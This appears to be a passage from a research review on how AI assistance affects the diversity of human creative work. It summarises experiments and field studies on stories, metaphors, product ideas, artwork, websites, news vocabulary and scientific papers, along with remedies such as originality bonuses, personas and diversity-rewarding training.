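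The reviews also combined different kinds of comparison. One of the four studies in Holzner and colleagues' diversity analysis, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with 60 models, according to their own table. Such a comparison leaves out the variety that users add. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that De Rooij and Biskjaer accepted only studies of people working with AI. But they also included comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Some of the later writers and artists probably didn't use AI, so these comparisons may understate its effect on those who did.

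De Rooij and Biskjaer searched for studies up to early 2026, whereas Holzner and colleagues stopped in May 2025. The figure of .334 is the better estimate of the average because it is based on almost five times as many studies. But it is a poor prediction for any particular task, because the effect depends on what people have to produce. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip.

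This seems to conflict with Meincke and colleagues' explanation for their one exception, that the task was too restrictive for diversity to fall much further. Both could be right. A brief about public transport has hundreds of reasonable answers, but it may lead a model to repeat a few of them. If a brief allows only a handful of answers, everyone's work will be similar with or without a model.

### Similar text or changed thinking?

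Users' work could become more alike because they receive similar text and keep some of it. A suggestion can also influence what people do next, through effects that psychologists have described. In anchoring, people start from the suggestion and do not move far enough away from it. In fixation, which is closely related, people who have seen one solution stay close to it and find it harder to think of others. People may also stop searching because a suggestion is good enough, even when they could easily have thought of something else.

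Doshi and Hauser interpret their results as anchoring. Stories by people who wrote alone had an average similarity of 82.85 to an unseen AI idea on the same subject. Stories by writers with access to AI were about four points more similar to an idea the writer had requested. This confirms that the ideas entered the stories, but the same increase would appear if the writers had simply liked the plots and felt free to abandon them.

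In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) recorded every keystroke so they could separate the model's words from the writer's. They hired 38 people with experience in writing or copyediting to write 300 essays of about 300 words on topics such as what students should learn at school. In each session, participants wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. When writing with a model, they could press the tab key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but did not have to accept any of the suggestions.

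Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, and measured how much the lists had in common. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model supplied about a third of the text, so heavier use does not explain the difference. InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output.

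The researchers then credited each key point to the writer or the model, whichever had supplied most of the matching sentence. Points from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3. The writers' own points were equally varied in both groups, and the phrases they typed themselves repeated no more often than those in essays written alone. Most of the added similarity in this experiment was therefore in text the model supplied.

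The result does not rule out that the model influenced the writers' thinking. If a writer rejects a suggestion and then makes the same argument in their own words, the argument counts as the writer's. Padmakumar and He also could not fairly compare the writers' own key points in assisted and unassisted essays, because the assisted writers had left some of their points to the model. When Bhat and colleagues reanalyzed the social media experiment described in the previous section, they found that suggestions predicted the topics of words that people had typed themselves.

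Testing people after the model is taken away shows more clearly whether it changed their thinking, since no new model text can enter the work. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), some participants first saw strategies written by a language model and then had to find ideas without help. Their ideas remained more alike than those of people who had received no model response. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) also reports greater similarity after people stopped using the chatbot. People may have become fixated on what they had seen, or they may have remembered it and chosen to reuse it.

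Anchoring and fixation cannot by themselves explain why a whole group's work becomes more alike. If each person stays close to a different example, the group's work can remain just as varied. Suppose two unaided people have the same idea 2% of the time, two suggestions from a model match 50% of the time, and a person's own idea matches a suggestion 2% of the time. If 30% of people adopt a suggestion, two finished works will match about 6% of the time. If 60% adopt one, they will match about 19% of the time. But if the suggestions matched only 2% of the time, the finished works would also match 2% of the time, no matter how many people adopted a suggestion.

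Wan and Kalman tested this by changing the suggestions. They first sent GPT-4 the same request 30 times, using Doshi and Hauser's prompt for a story about another planet. The resulting plots had an average similarity of 91.0 on the 100-point scale. They then had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented people with different backgrounds and tastes, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots written as different people averaged 82.9.

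When new participants wrote stories with access to these more varied plots, their stories were no more similar than those of people working alone. Similarity was 90.6 for people working alone, 90.1 for those who could get one plot and 90.2 for those who could get five. Similarity between pairs of stories was significantly lower in the one-plot group than among people working alone, but a more cautious analysis of the same data found no significant difference.

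The experiment was small, with 97 stories compared with Doshi and Hauser's 293, but the confidence intervals for both groups exclude increases in similarity as large as those Doshi and Hauser found. Its weakness is that Wan and Kalman gave no participants plots from the original request. The two experiments also used different models, and everyone in the newer one wrote about another planet. A third group given the original, repetitive plots would have shown whether the more varied plots made the difference.

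*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* also suggests that random sampling may have helped to prevent overlap between people's ideas. Some participants saw lists of seven ideas, drawn at random from 20 for each object. In another large online experiment, AI examples made the group's ideas more varied. A group's diversity therefore seems to depend more on whether people see the same suggestions than on whether they use AI.

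The idea that people settle for what is good enough has the least direct support. It fits the 70% acceptance rate for suggestions in Padmakumar and He's experiment, and Doshi and Hauser's finding that only a quarter of writers who could request up to five ideas requested all five. But people may also accept a suggestion because it is better than anything they had in mind. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could vary how much originality is rewarded and see whether people reject more suggestions when the reward is larger.

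### Short tasks, online participants and older models

Most of this evidence comes from work that people finished in one sitting. Padmakumar and He's essays took about 15 minutes each, and Doshi and Hauser's stories had eight sentences. A novelist or designer revises for months, and in that time could drop the model's first suggestion but also take on many more. Doshi and Hauser expect the effect to weaken in longer stories if a short idea gives the writer too little guidance. They also note that suggestions for images or music might work differently.

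Doshi and Hauser deliberately recruited ordinary people rather than professional authors, and did not pay them extra for originality. Participants could not ask the model for a different kind of idea or discuss an idea with it. These limits help identify the effect of the suggestions, but they also remove ways an experienced user might make the output more varied. Participants also worked alone, so the results do not show how a team would combine or discard the same suggestions.

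As in Wenger and Kenett's study, some online participants in the unaided groups may have secretly used AI, which would probably make the measured effect of AI too small. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that paid online workers often use language models. Doshi and Hauser excluded three people who admitted using AI from their unaided group, and Wan and Kalman did the same, but others may not have admitted it.

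Similarity scores measure how alike stories are but not what they have in common, so Doshi and Hauser's result would be the same whether the AI ideas had moved the stories towards rescues, betrayals or happy endings.

These experiments mainly used GPT-3, InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied suggestions from most later models, which should make users' work less similar. Better suggestions could make it more similar, because people would have less reason to reject them.

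## When does the narrowing shrink or disappear?

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study received AI ideas at the start, earned nothing extra for originality and could not change the prompt. Researchers have since varied each of these conditions and found that the loss of diversity depends on them. Some remedies lower the quality of the work, and some change the direction of the ideas more than their diversity.

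### Who has the idea

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) separated help with ideas from help with wording. Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to write metaphors about unpleasant experiences, such as the most boring class they had ever taken, and to explain briefly why each metaphor fitted. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages between them.

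One group wrote metaphors alone. Another saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing each metaphor. The last group wrote each metaphor themselves and then saw five suggested explanations for it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group on the same subject, so lower numbers mean more diversity.

| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
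|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made the metaphors more alike, while AI explanations hardly changed them. The second result is almost guaranteed by the design, because people in the explanation group came up with their metaphors without the model. When Dong and Yakura compared whole answers, including the explanations, the texts with AI explanations were clearly more alike than unaided ones, and at least as alike as those based on AI ideas. People who have their own ideas but use AI to explain them therefore keep the variety in their ideas but lose some of it in the text. A designer may not mind if everyone's product pitches sound the same as long as the products differ, but the loss matters more in an essay, where the explanation is much of what the writer creates.

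Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. Dong and Yakura stress that this advantage became undetectable with AI ideas. But their test of whether the gap had shrunk was not significant (p = 0.28), so the change may be due to chance.

The writers had some reason to prefer AI ideas. Independent raters scored native speakers' metaphors 4.8 points out of 100 higher for novelty and surprise when the writers had seen AI ideas, and 2.9 points higher when they had seen only AI explanations. Non-native speakers' scores did not clearly change with either kind of help.

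*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite situation, in which AI does most of the work and a person does one job. Each story went through six stages: planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, filled the AI roles. The table shows how diverse the finished stories were and how much of the diversity gap between all-AI and all-human stories each arrangement closed.

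| Human role | Diversity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0% |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | about 7% |
| Drafting | 0.28 | about 26% |
| Planning | 0.36 | about 49% |
| Revising | 0.40 | about 62% |
| All stages | 0.53 | 100% |

Human reviewers made almost no difference, because they could only give advice and the AI revisers seldom followed it. Staff comments are therefore unlikely to add much variety when a company has AI do the writing.

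A human plan had a more lasting effect than a human draft. Stories that people drafted from an AI plan started out about as varied as stories that AI drafted from a human plan, but they lost more of their variety in the later AI stages. In the all-AI chains, more than half of the changes to story elements were paraphrases or added detail, so an AI reviser tends to keep the plot it receives.

The revisers' lead is partly due to the experiment's design, because people revised each story twice but planned it only once, and no AI edited the text after the last human revision. Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best compromise, because stories with human revisers had the lowest average creativity rating of the four mixed arrangements (4.54 out of 7, compared with 5.10 for all-AI stories). However, the differences in creativity between the four arrangements were not statistically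 significant. With about 24 stories in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it is still uncertain how much, if at all, human revision lowers creativity.

Neither experiment measured which kinds of idea the people and the AI tended towards. But whoever supplies an idea largely sets its direction, and an AI that only polishes the wording doesn't change that direction.

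### Rewards for being different

People who get better ratings with AI ideas have little reason to avoid them unless they lose something by being like everyone else, as they can in a market. Raghavan's *Competition and diversity in generative AI* (2024) models producers who choose what kind of content to make and earn less when others make the same kind.

For example, suppose customers spend 100 in total on a familiar product and 20 on a rare one, and companies that sell the same product split its sales equally.

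| Number of companies | Each earns if all sell the familiar product | The first to switch to the rare product earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 20 |

With six companies, the rare product pays better, even though its market is only a fifth as large. With four, all stay with the familiar product, because a company that switched would give up 25 in sales to earn 20. This leaves too little diversity, since if one did switch, total sales would rise from 100 to 120 and customers who wanted the rare product could buy it. The switching company's three rivals would share the 25 it gave up, but a company doesn't count its rivals' gains when it chooses what to sell.

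Raghavan proves a more general version of both results. Competing producers make less varied content than would be best overall, but stronger competition makes their content more varied. A model that gives the best single answer can therefore be a poor choice once many competitors use it.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether people respond to such incentives. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini as they wrote. The researchers also randomly assigned participants either to compete for a limited number of bonuses for the most original work or to earn a bonus if their work met a standard of technical quality.

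Most people with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many opened with someone waking up. According to the embedding measures, the first AI drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. Editing also changed the direction of the stories. On a map of the embeddings, the AI drafts formed a separate cluster, and later drafts moved towards the stories people wrote alone.

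Even so, finished work made with AI was usually less varied than work made without it. In 19 of 28 comparisons using embeddings, different people's work was significantly more similar with AI.

The originality bonus closed part of this gap. Among people writing camera pitches with AI, those competing to be original produced significantly more varied work on six of the seven embedding measures, though still less varied than the work of people without AI. AI-assisted stories were also more varied with the bonus on most measures, but none of the differences was significant, perhaps because that trial was half the size.

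People aiming for originality still used the model but kept less of its text. In the median camera pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI under the originality bonus, compared with 87% under the quality bonus.

These results may overstate the effect of an originality bonus. The quality standard for pitches included how well people communicated the camera's features, which probably encouraged them to repeat the same specifications. No group worked without a bonus, so some of the difference may come from the quality bonus making pitches more alike.

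A language model acting as judge gave modestly lower technical scores to work written for the originality bonus. Lower quality doesn't fully explain this work's greater variety, because among AI-assisted pitches with the same technical score, those written for the bonus were more varied than the others at every score from 5 to 8, the top of the scale.

### Questions instead of rewrites

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, varied what the model did with a person's idea. They asked 486 people for new uses for car features such as cameras and speakers. In the rewriting version, a participant typed an idea in up to ten words and GPT-4.1 expanded it. In the questioning version, the model offered facts and analogies to help the participant think of alternatives, then asked questions about the one they chose. Other participants received suggestions, an ordinary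 chat window or no AI. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas.

| Version | Diversity | Quality | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| No AI | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |

Having the model ask people questions and having it rewrite their ideas both improved quality significantly compared with no AI, but the questions led to much more varied ideas. Answering them also took more effort. In a sample of conversations from the rewriting version, 90% of participants accepted the model's text without developing it further.

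Some of the difference may be in the wording, since people wrote more of the final text themselves when the model asked questions. Only the rewriting version had a ten-word limit, which also gave the model more room to fill in the idea.

Maier and colleagues removed that difference in a second experiment, in which 640 people proposed products for British university students and every first idea had the same word limit. Questions again produced more varied ideas than rewriting, but this time they produced less varied ideas than ordinary chat. Suggestions, which had done poorly with car features, produced much more varied ideas than rewriting. A new version that rewrote the idea in several steps, letting people choose between options, produced ideas about as varied as those from questions.

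A single rewrite produced the least varied ideas of any AI version in both experiments, but the best alternative depended on the task. Ordinary chat kept ideas varied without making them better than ideas people had without AI. Maier and colleagues suspect that some of the variety in the first experiment came from ideas that ignored the limits of the task. Questions improved the quality of ideas in both experiments.

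### Showing people what is common

Unlike the companies in Raghavan's model, people using a chatbot usually can't tell how crowded each idea is. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool that shows them. The tool samples 12 answers to the user's request, averages their embeddings, and displays the answers on a map with a yellow zone where they cluster. A slider sets how far the next answer should be from that zone.

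To make an answer less typical, the tool lowers the model's scores for possible next tokens that a smaller model also scores highly. It also penalizes phrases that recurred in the 12 samples and blocks very improbable tokens to keep the text readable.

On a strong setting, the tool increased the distance from the usual answer by 85% to 167%, depending on the type of task, but these percentages don't measure how much the answers differ from one another. For creative prompts, the average distance from the usual answer rose from 0.27 to 0.50, while the average distance between answers rose only from 0.40 to 0.49. The tool therefore changed the direction of the answers more than their diversity. If thousands of people used the slider to move away from the same usual answer, many of their new answers could still be similar to one another.

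The answers also became slightly less relevant to the prompt at higher settings. Even so, 16 regular AI users rated the strongly shifted answers as more coherent and useful than ordinary ones. Before hearing an explanation of the map, six of the 16 thought its yellow zone marked the best answers, and only four understood that it marked the common ones. People who misread the map this way could move towards the ideas it was meant to help them avoid. The participants only judged finished answers, so the study does not show whether a group using the tool would produce more varied work.

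### Asking for answers with probabilities

Users can also get more variety from an ordinary chatbot by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues call their method verbalized sampling. To get a joke about coffee, for example:

1. Ask for five jokes, each with its probability, drawn at random from the full range of possible jokes.
2. Pick one of the five at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
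3. For more jokes, repeat the request or ask for five more in the same conversation.

For less common answers, the user can ask for jokes whose probability is below 10%, or below some lower limit.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. If the request is for one joke, that response is a familiar joke, but if it is for jokes with probabilities, the response is a set that roughly reflects the range of jokes in the training text. The model writes the probabilities as part of its text, so they need not match how often it would tell each joke.

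In creative writing tests, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking for one answer at a time. People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and these ratings show how much of the gain comes from simply asking for a list.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
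| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all of the improvement. For stories it gave almost none, and asking for probabilities made the difference.

The basic method somewhat lowered quality, as scored by a language model, but less so in larger models. Having larger models reason first, or spreading the request over several turns, improved quality instead of lowering it.

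These diversity scores count every answer in the list, but a user normally keeps one. If everyone picks the answer they like best, their choices may converge again. Picking at random avoids this, but people who want a good joke will be reluctant to do it.

Verbalized sampling also reproduces biases in the training data. On questions with many correct answers, it brought the frequencies of the model's answers closer to those in a collection of training text. Suppose 80% of the product ideas in that text are apps, the model normally proposes apps 95% of the time, and product teams working alone propose them 50% of the time. The method would bring the model closer to 80%, so its ideas would be more varied but would still lean towards apps much more than the teams' ideas.

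### Different starting points

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two reasons why a model's ideas overlap. First, separate sessions with a model all start from the same place, whereas people start from different knowledge and experience. Second, models become fixated on their early ideas within a session, as people do.

The researchers asked 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. To avoid mistaking varied wording for varied ideas, they sorted the products by type of exercise or health goal, psychological need met, and physical or digital form. Of the 810 possible combinations, people's ideas covered 208 and GPT-4o's covered 89.

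Deng and colleagues then gave each session a different persona. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised GPT-4o's total to 164, and randomly chosen ordinary characters, such as an award-winning ink chemist, raised it to 208, the same as people's total. But the ten ideas from each ordinary character varied less than the model's ideas in a session without a persona.

This fixation also fell when the prompt had the model write ten short titles, then revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, before describing the products in full. Across 83 sessions, ordinary characters who followed these steps covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people working without them. The same steps did not help people, who covered 184 combinations when they used them.

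Dong and Yakura had less success with personas. They gave models the backgrounds of their real participants, including age, education and native language, but the best model reached only 75% of the diversity of people writing alone. One possible reason is that an unusual job or hobby suggests more specific ideas than a list of demographic facts. The studies also measured diversity differently. Deng and colleagues found that embeddings gave the same ranking of groups as their categories but exaggerated the gap between people and the model. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while GPT-4o's smart kettlebell and smart skipping rope scored 0.71.

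This kind of help may matter more with newer models. The first ideas from ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol covered about 4 categories on average, compared with 9 for GPT-4o and 14 for ten people. Combining ordinary characters with revised titles still produced the most varied ideas with the newer model.

Personas can also change the direction of ideas. Deng and colleagues suggest that a fitness company could include a rural user with no gym nearby and a mother returning to exercise after giving birth. Personas reduce the narrowing across a whole market only if different AI users get different ones. How personas affect quality is also unclear, because the experiments counted combinations and did not test whether the extra products were useful.

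### How much can prompting recover?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their work on Olmo 3 that changing how people use a finished model cannot by itself fix the loss of diversity. They suppressed the model's written reasoning, which mostly failed to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a different change, rewording the prompt to ask for several answers with probabilities, and found that it raised measured diversity. The Olmo 3 result is little evidence about whether that kind of prompt works.

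The poems by Tulu 3 models suggest that each side is partly right. When Zhang and colleagues requested one poem at a time, the diversity score fell from 45.4 before training to 10.8 after it. Verbalized sampling raised the trained model's score to about 30, recovering a little over half of what training had removed.

With verbalized sampling, the score had already fallen to about 30 after fine-tuning on example answers, and it stayed there through the later stages. Preference training seems to have made some poems unlikely but still possible to produce with this prompt, while fine-tuning on examples caused a loss that the prompt could not reverse. That would fit Karouzos and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its variety when it learned from examples. As with the base model's stories, though, some of the lost variety may have been in bad poems.

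Prompting also reduces the narrowing only for people who know about the technique and make the effort to use it. To reduce it for people who type a plain request, developers would have to change the model or the hidden instructions that a product adds.

### Rewarding variety in training

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards both. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and a classifier judges which of them say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In simplified form, the reward is

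reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a request for a product idea.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same app, proposed six times | 0.9 | 2/7 | 0.26 each |
| A different, fairly good product | 0.7 | 7/7 | 0.70 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 7/7 | 0.10 |

A reward for quality alone would be highest for the app. DARLING gives a higher reward to the fairly good alternative, and because it multiplies the quality and diversity scores, nonsense gets little reward for being different. As the app becomes less common, its diversity score rises again, so training does not eliminate it completely. This works against the feedback loop that d'Aliberti and colleagues described, in which an early lead keeps growing.

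In tests of creative writing and general instruction-following, models trained this way gave better and more novel answers than models trained on quality alone. On competition mathematics, they were more often right on the first attempt and also solved more problems when allowed several attempts.

A reward for variety doesn't necessarily correct a bias in direction. Eight apps would earn the full diversity reward if the classifier treated them as different ideas, even if the request could equally well have led to physical products. Fine-tuning on varied human answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey responses and programs, could change both diversity and direction, but the model would then learn the leanings of the people who wrote the answers.

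## Can the effect be seen in real art, software and science?

Artists, web designers and scientists choose whether to use AI. Those who do may already be more productive, or more drawn to popular subjects, so a difference between users and non-users may not be an effect of AI. Assigning AI at random would avoid this problem, but researchers can rarely do that over months of real work, so they follow the same people before and after they start using AI, or compare collections of finished work. Neither method rules out every other explanation.

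### More pictures on an art website

*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024), the first of two studies of a large art-sharing website, followed more than 50,000 of the site's users. About 5,800 of them were artists who had started to use programs such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which produce a picture from a written description. Zhou and Lee compared the change in these artists' work with the change in other artists' work over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between the groups, such as talent, and events that affect everyone, such as a redesign of the website.

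After adopting AI, artists posted about 25% more pictures. Six months after adoption, other users marked a picture as a favourite in about 3% of views, up from 2%.

Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of a picture's content (what it shows) separately from the novelty of its visual style. On average, both fell. The most novel content became more novel, though this increase was only marginally significant, while the most novel styles became less novel. AI users as a group therefore seem to have reached a few new subjects while their pictures came to look more alike.

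The second study, Zhou, Lee and Gu's *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (2025), covered 31,076 artists on the site from August 2021 to December 2023. The researchers extracted each picture's subject as text, so that the typical look of AI images would not influence the result. They treated each subject as a point in space and found the smallest shape without dents that enclosed all of a group's points. They counted pictures at the corners as novel because nothing else in the group lay further out in that direction.

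The AI users and a matched group of non-users had similar shapes before Midjourney's first release in February 2022. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released in October 2022, the AI users' shape grew faster and gained more corners. Averaged over the period after Midjourney's release, the AI users' output of novel pictures rose 2.2% relative to the non-users'. But when Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the number of pictures each group made, the gain became a loss of 2.1%. AI users found more new subjects because they made more pictures, though each picture was less likely to contain a new subject.

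An example with invented shares shows how the total can rise while the rate falls. In the example, output grows by 25%, as in the first study.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Share with a new subject | 2% | 1.8% |
| Pictures with a new subject | 40 | 45 |

With 25% more pictures, the website has more new subjects in total as long as more than 1.6% of its pictures show one. But a visitor who looks at 500 random pictures will see nine new subjects instead of ten, so the gain reaches the public only if someone finds the unusual pictures and shows them to people.

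The range of a group's work can also widen while its collective diversity falls. Suppose four pictures lie on a line at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. They span 6 units, and the average distance between two of them is 3.3. With AI, the group makes eight pictures, with one at position 1, six at position 5 and one at position 9. These span 8 units, but the average distance is only 2. A study could therefore find expansion or homogenization, depending on whether it measured the outermost works or the average distance.

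AI also changed who found the new subjects. Before these programs appeared, the top 10% of contributors among artists who later adopted AI made nearly 35% of that group's novel pictures. By the end of 2023, the top 10%'s share had fallen to about 23%, while the top 10% of non-users still made more than 30% of the novel pictures in their group. Artists who had explored few subjects before adopting AI increased their output the most, and those who had already explored widely barely increased theirs.

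This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of users with non-users, but it does not prove that AI caused the changes. A burst of enthusiasm might lead an artist both to try a new tool and to make more pictures. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and concluded that it did not explain their results. Zhou and colleagues still describe their findings as suggestive of a causal relationship, because they could not rule out every hidden difference between the groups. Some supposed non-users may have used AI secretly, although the main conclusions held in simulations where up to 30% of them had. The site attracts mainly hobbyists, and a picture can be very different from all the others without being good.

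### Seventy-three websites from one course

In vibe coding, a person describes software in ordinary language and an AI system builds it. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 promotional websites that graduate students made for a course, mostly with a service called Lovable. Each student chose a different real business, such as a taco truck, a veterinary clinic or a wedding photographer. The marking scheme rewarded original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

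The study has no comparison group because the researchers did not assign anyone to build a site without AI. The students also shared an instructor, a lecture, examples and a marking scheme, and some of them pasted text from the assignment into their prompts. Any of these could have made the sites more alike.

Boussioux and colleagues calculated an embedding for an image of each full homepage and used a version of the Vendi score to estimate that the 73 sites amounted to about 12 effective designs. The businesses fell into 31 types, or 21.6 effective types after the researchers allowed for some being more common than others. They conclude that the designs varied much less than the businesses.

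These two numbers are hard to compare. A barber and a nail salon count as completely different business types, whereas the Vendi score falls whenever two pages partly resemble each other. The score also depends on how much of each page is included. When Boussioux and colleagues used only the top of each homepage, which a visitor sees first, they found 24.2 effective designs, more than the number of effective business types. They caution that cropping the images shifts similarity levels, so this figure does not show that the designs were more varied than the businesses. It does show that the ratio of 12 to 21.6 does not measure how much diversity AI removed.

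Some of the repetition is easy to see without a similarity score. Half the sites used the typeface Inter for their main text, and more than half used one of two serif typefaces for their headings. The most similar pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.86, were sites for two IT consultancies, both with dark backgrounds and sections arranged in the same pattern. But there are no websites from a comparable group that did not use AI, so we can't tell how unusual this is. Earlier researchers found that websites were already growing more alike after 2007, partly because developers shared software libraries. Boussioux and colleagues plan to compare the students' sites with sites from design agencies and from older template services.

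The study is more useful for showing how an AI system's default choices can persist even when a person wants to be original. Nine students recorded themselves building their sites and thinking aloud. They made 440 judgments of the AI's work. Most were about whether the site worked or looked nice, and only 15 were about originality. The researchers used another AI model to sort the remarks and had not finished checking its work, so the exact counts are provisional.

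In a survey, the students said they felt mostly in charge of the design, but those who felt more in charge did not make more distinctive sites (r = 0.06). The students also showed their sites to business owners and potential customers. In 65 written accounts of this feedback, the researchers found no request to make a site look less like other websites. Owners asked for correct opening hours and working links, which they could check without looking at other sites.

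Jo and Raghavan found that a bonus for originality made AI-assisted work more varied. The marking scheme may have had the same effect here, but every student had the same incentive, so the study cannot show whether the sites would have been even more alike without it.

### The same words in 34 languages

Researchers can look for traces of AI in news archives even when nobody knows who used it. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, began by identifying words that a model uses more than journalists do. For each language, he gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, then compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and in 16 of the journalists'.

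The model overused words with similar meanings in unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among its 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and words for "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18. Juzek suggests that preferences learned mainly from English may carry over to other languages.

He then took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and checked how often they appeared in news before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose by 15.1% on average, while words that the model and journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common. Use of the overused words rose in 26 languages, including English (by 25.5%) and German (by 70.8%), but fell in eight, including Persian (by 33.2%) and Japanese (by 29.9%).

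The way Juzek picked the words explains little of the increase. Some words may have looked overused only because journalists happened to use them rarely in the sample, and such words would tend to become more common later even without AI. But when he required each word to appear at least ten times in the journalists' endings, the average increase was still 11.5%.

The evidence is correlational. The archive's mix of news sources changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that change because the archive does not record which source each sentence came from. Some of the words had also been rising slowly before 2022. Journalists may have published AI-written text, picked up the words from reading such text, or used them more for unrelated reasons.

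Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would have changed the direction of the vocabulary without necessarily reducing its diversity. News writers could use "emphasize" more often and still use as many different words as before. Juzek says his results do not mean languages are becoming more similar overall. We also can't tell from word counts whether journalists chose different stories.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

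*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers applied a language model to the titles and abstracts and identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI in the research.

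Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations, which implies about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Hao and colleagues treated the last author listed on a paper as the project's leader.

Prolific scientists are more likely to count as AI users because each paper is another chance to use AI. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of involving AI, about 2% of scientists with three papers would have used it at least once, compared with about 20% of those with thirty. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. That makes prior success a less likely explanation, but these scientists may still have differed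 in ambition, funding or access to data.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers, using a model trained on scientific literature.
2. In each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random.
3. They calculated the centre of each sample, c, by averaging its embeddings.
4. They measured the distance from the centre to the paper furthest from it:

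   knowledge extent = max |pᵢ − c|, where pᵢ is the embedding of paper i

5. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians.

The knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Since this measure depends on a single paper in each sample, Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics, and AI papers were again more concentrated.

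Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but they only compared AI papers with other papers. A narrow group of AI papers would shrink the overall range only if scientists dropped other topics to write them, and this comparison cannot detect that. Papers that share any method may also be closer together because their abstracts use the same technical words. A comparison with papers that use electron microscopes, for example, would help show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

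Most of the AI in the study also could not have suggested a research topic. The data go back to 1980, and common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise patterns in images. Large language models became common only in the most recent years. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in those years but call this part of the analysis preliminary. Their method also misses AI use that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract, so a chemist who got an idea from ChatGPT would normally count as a non-user.

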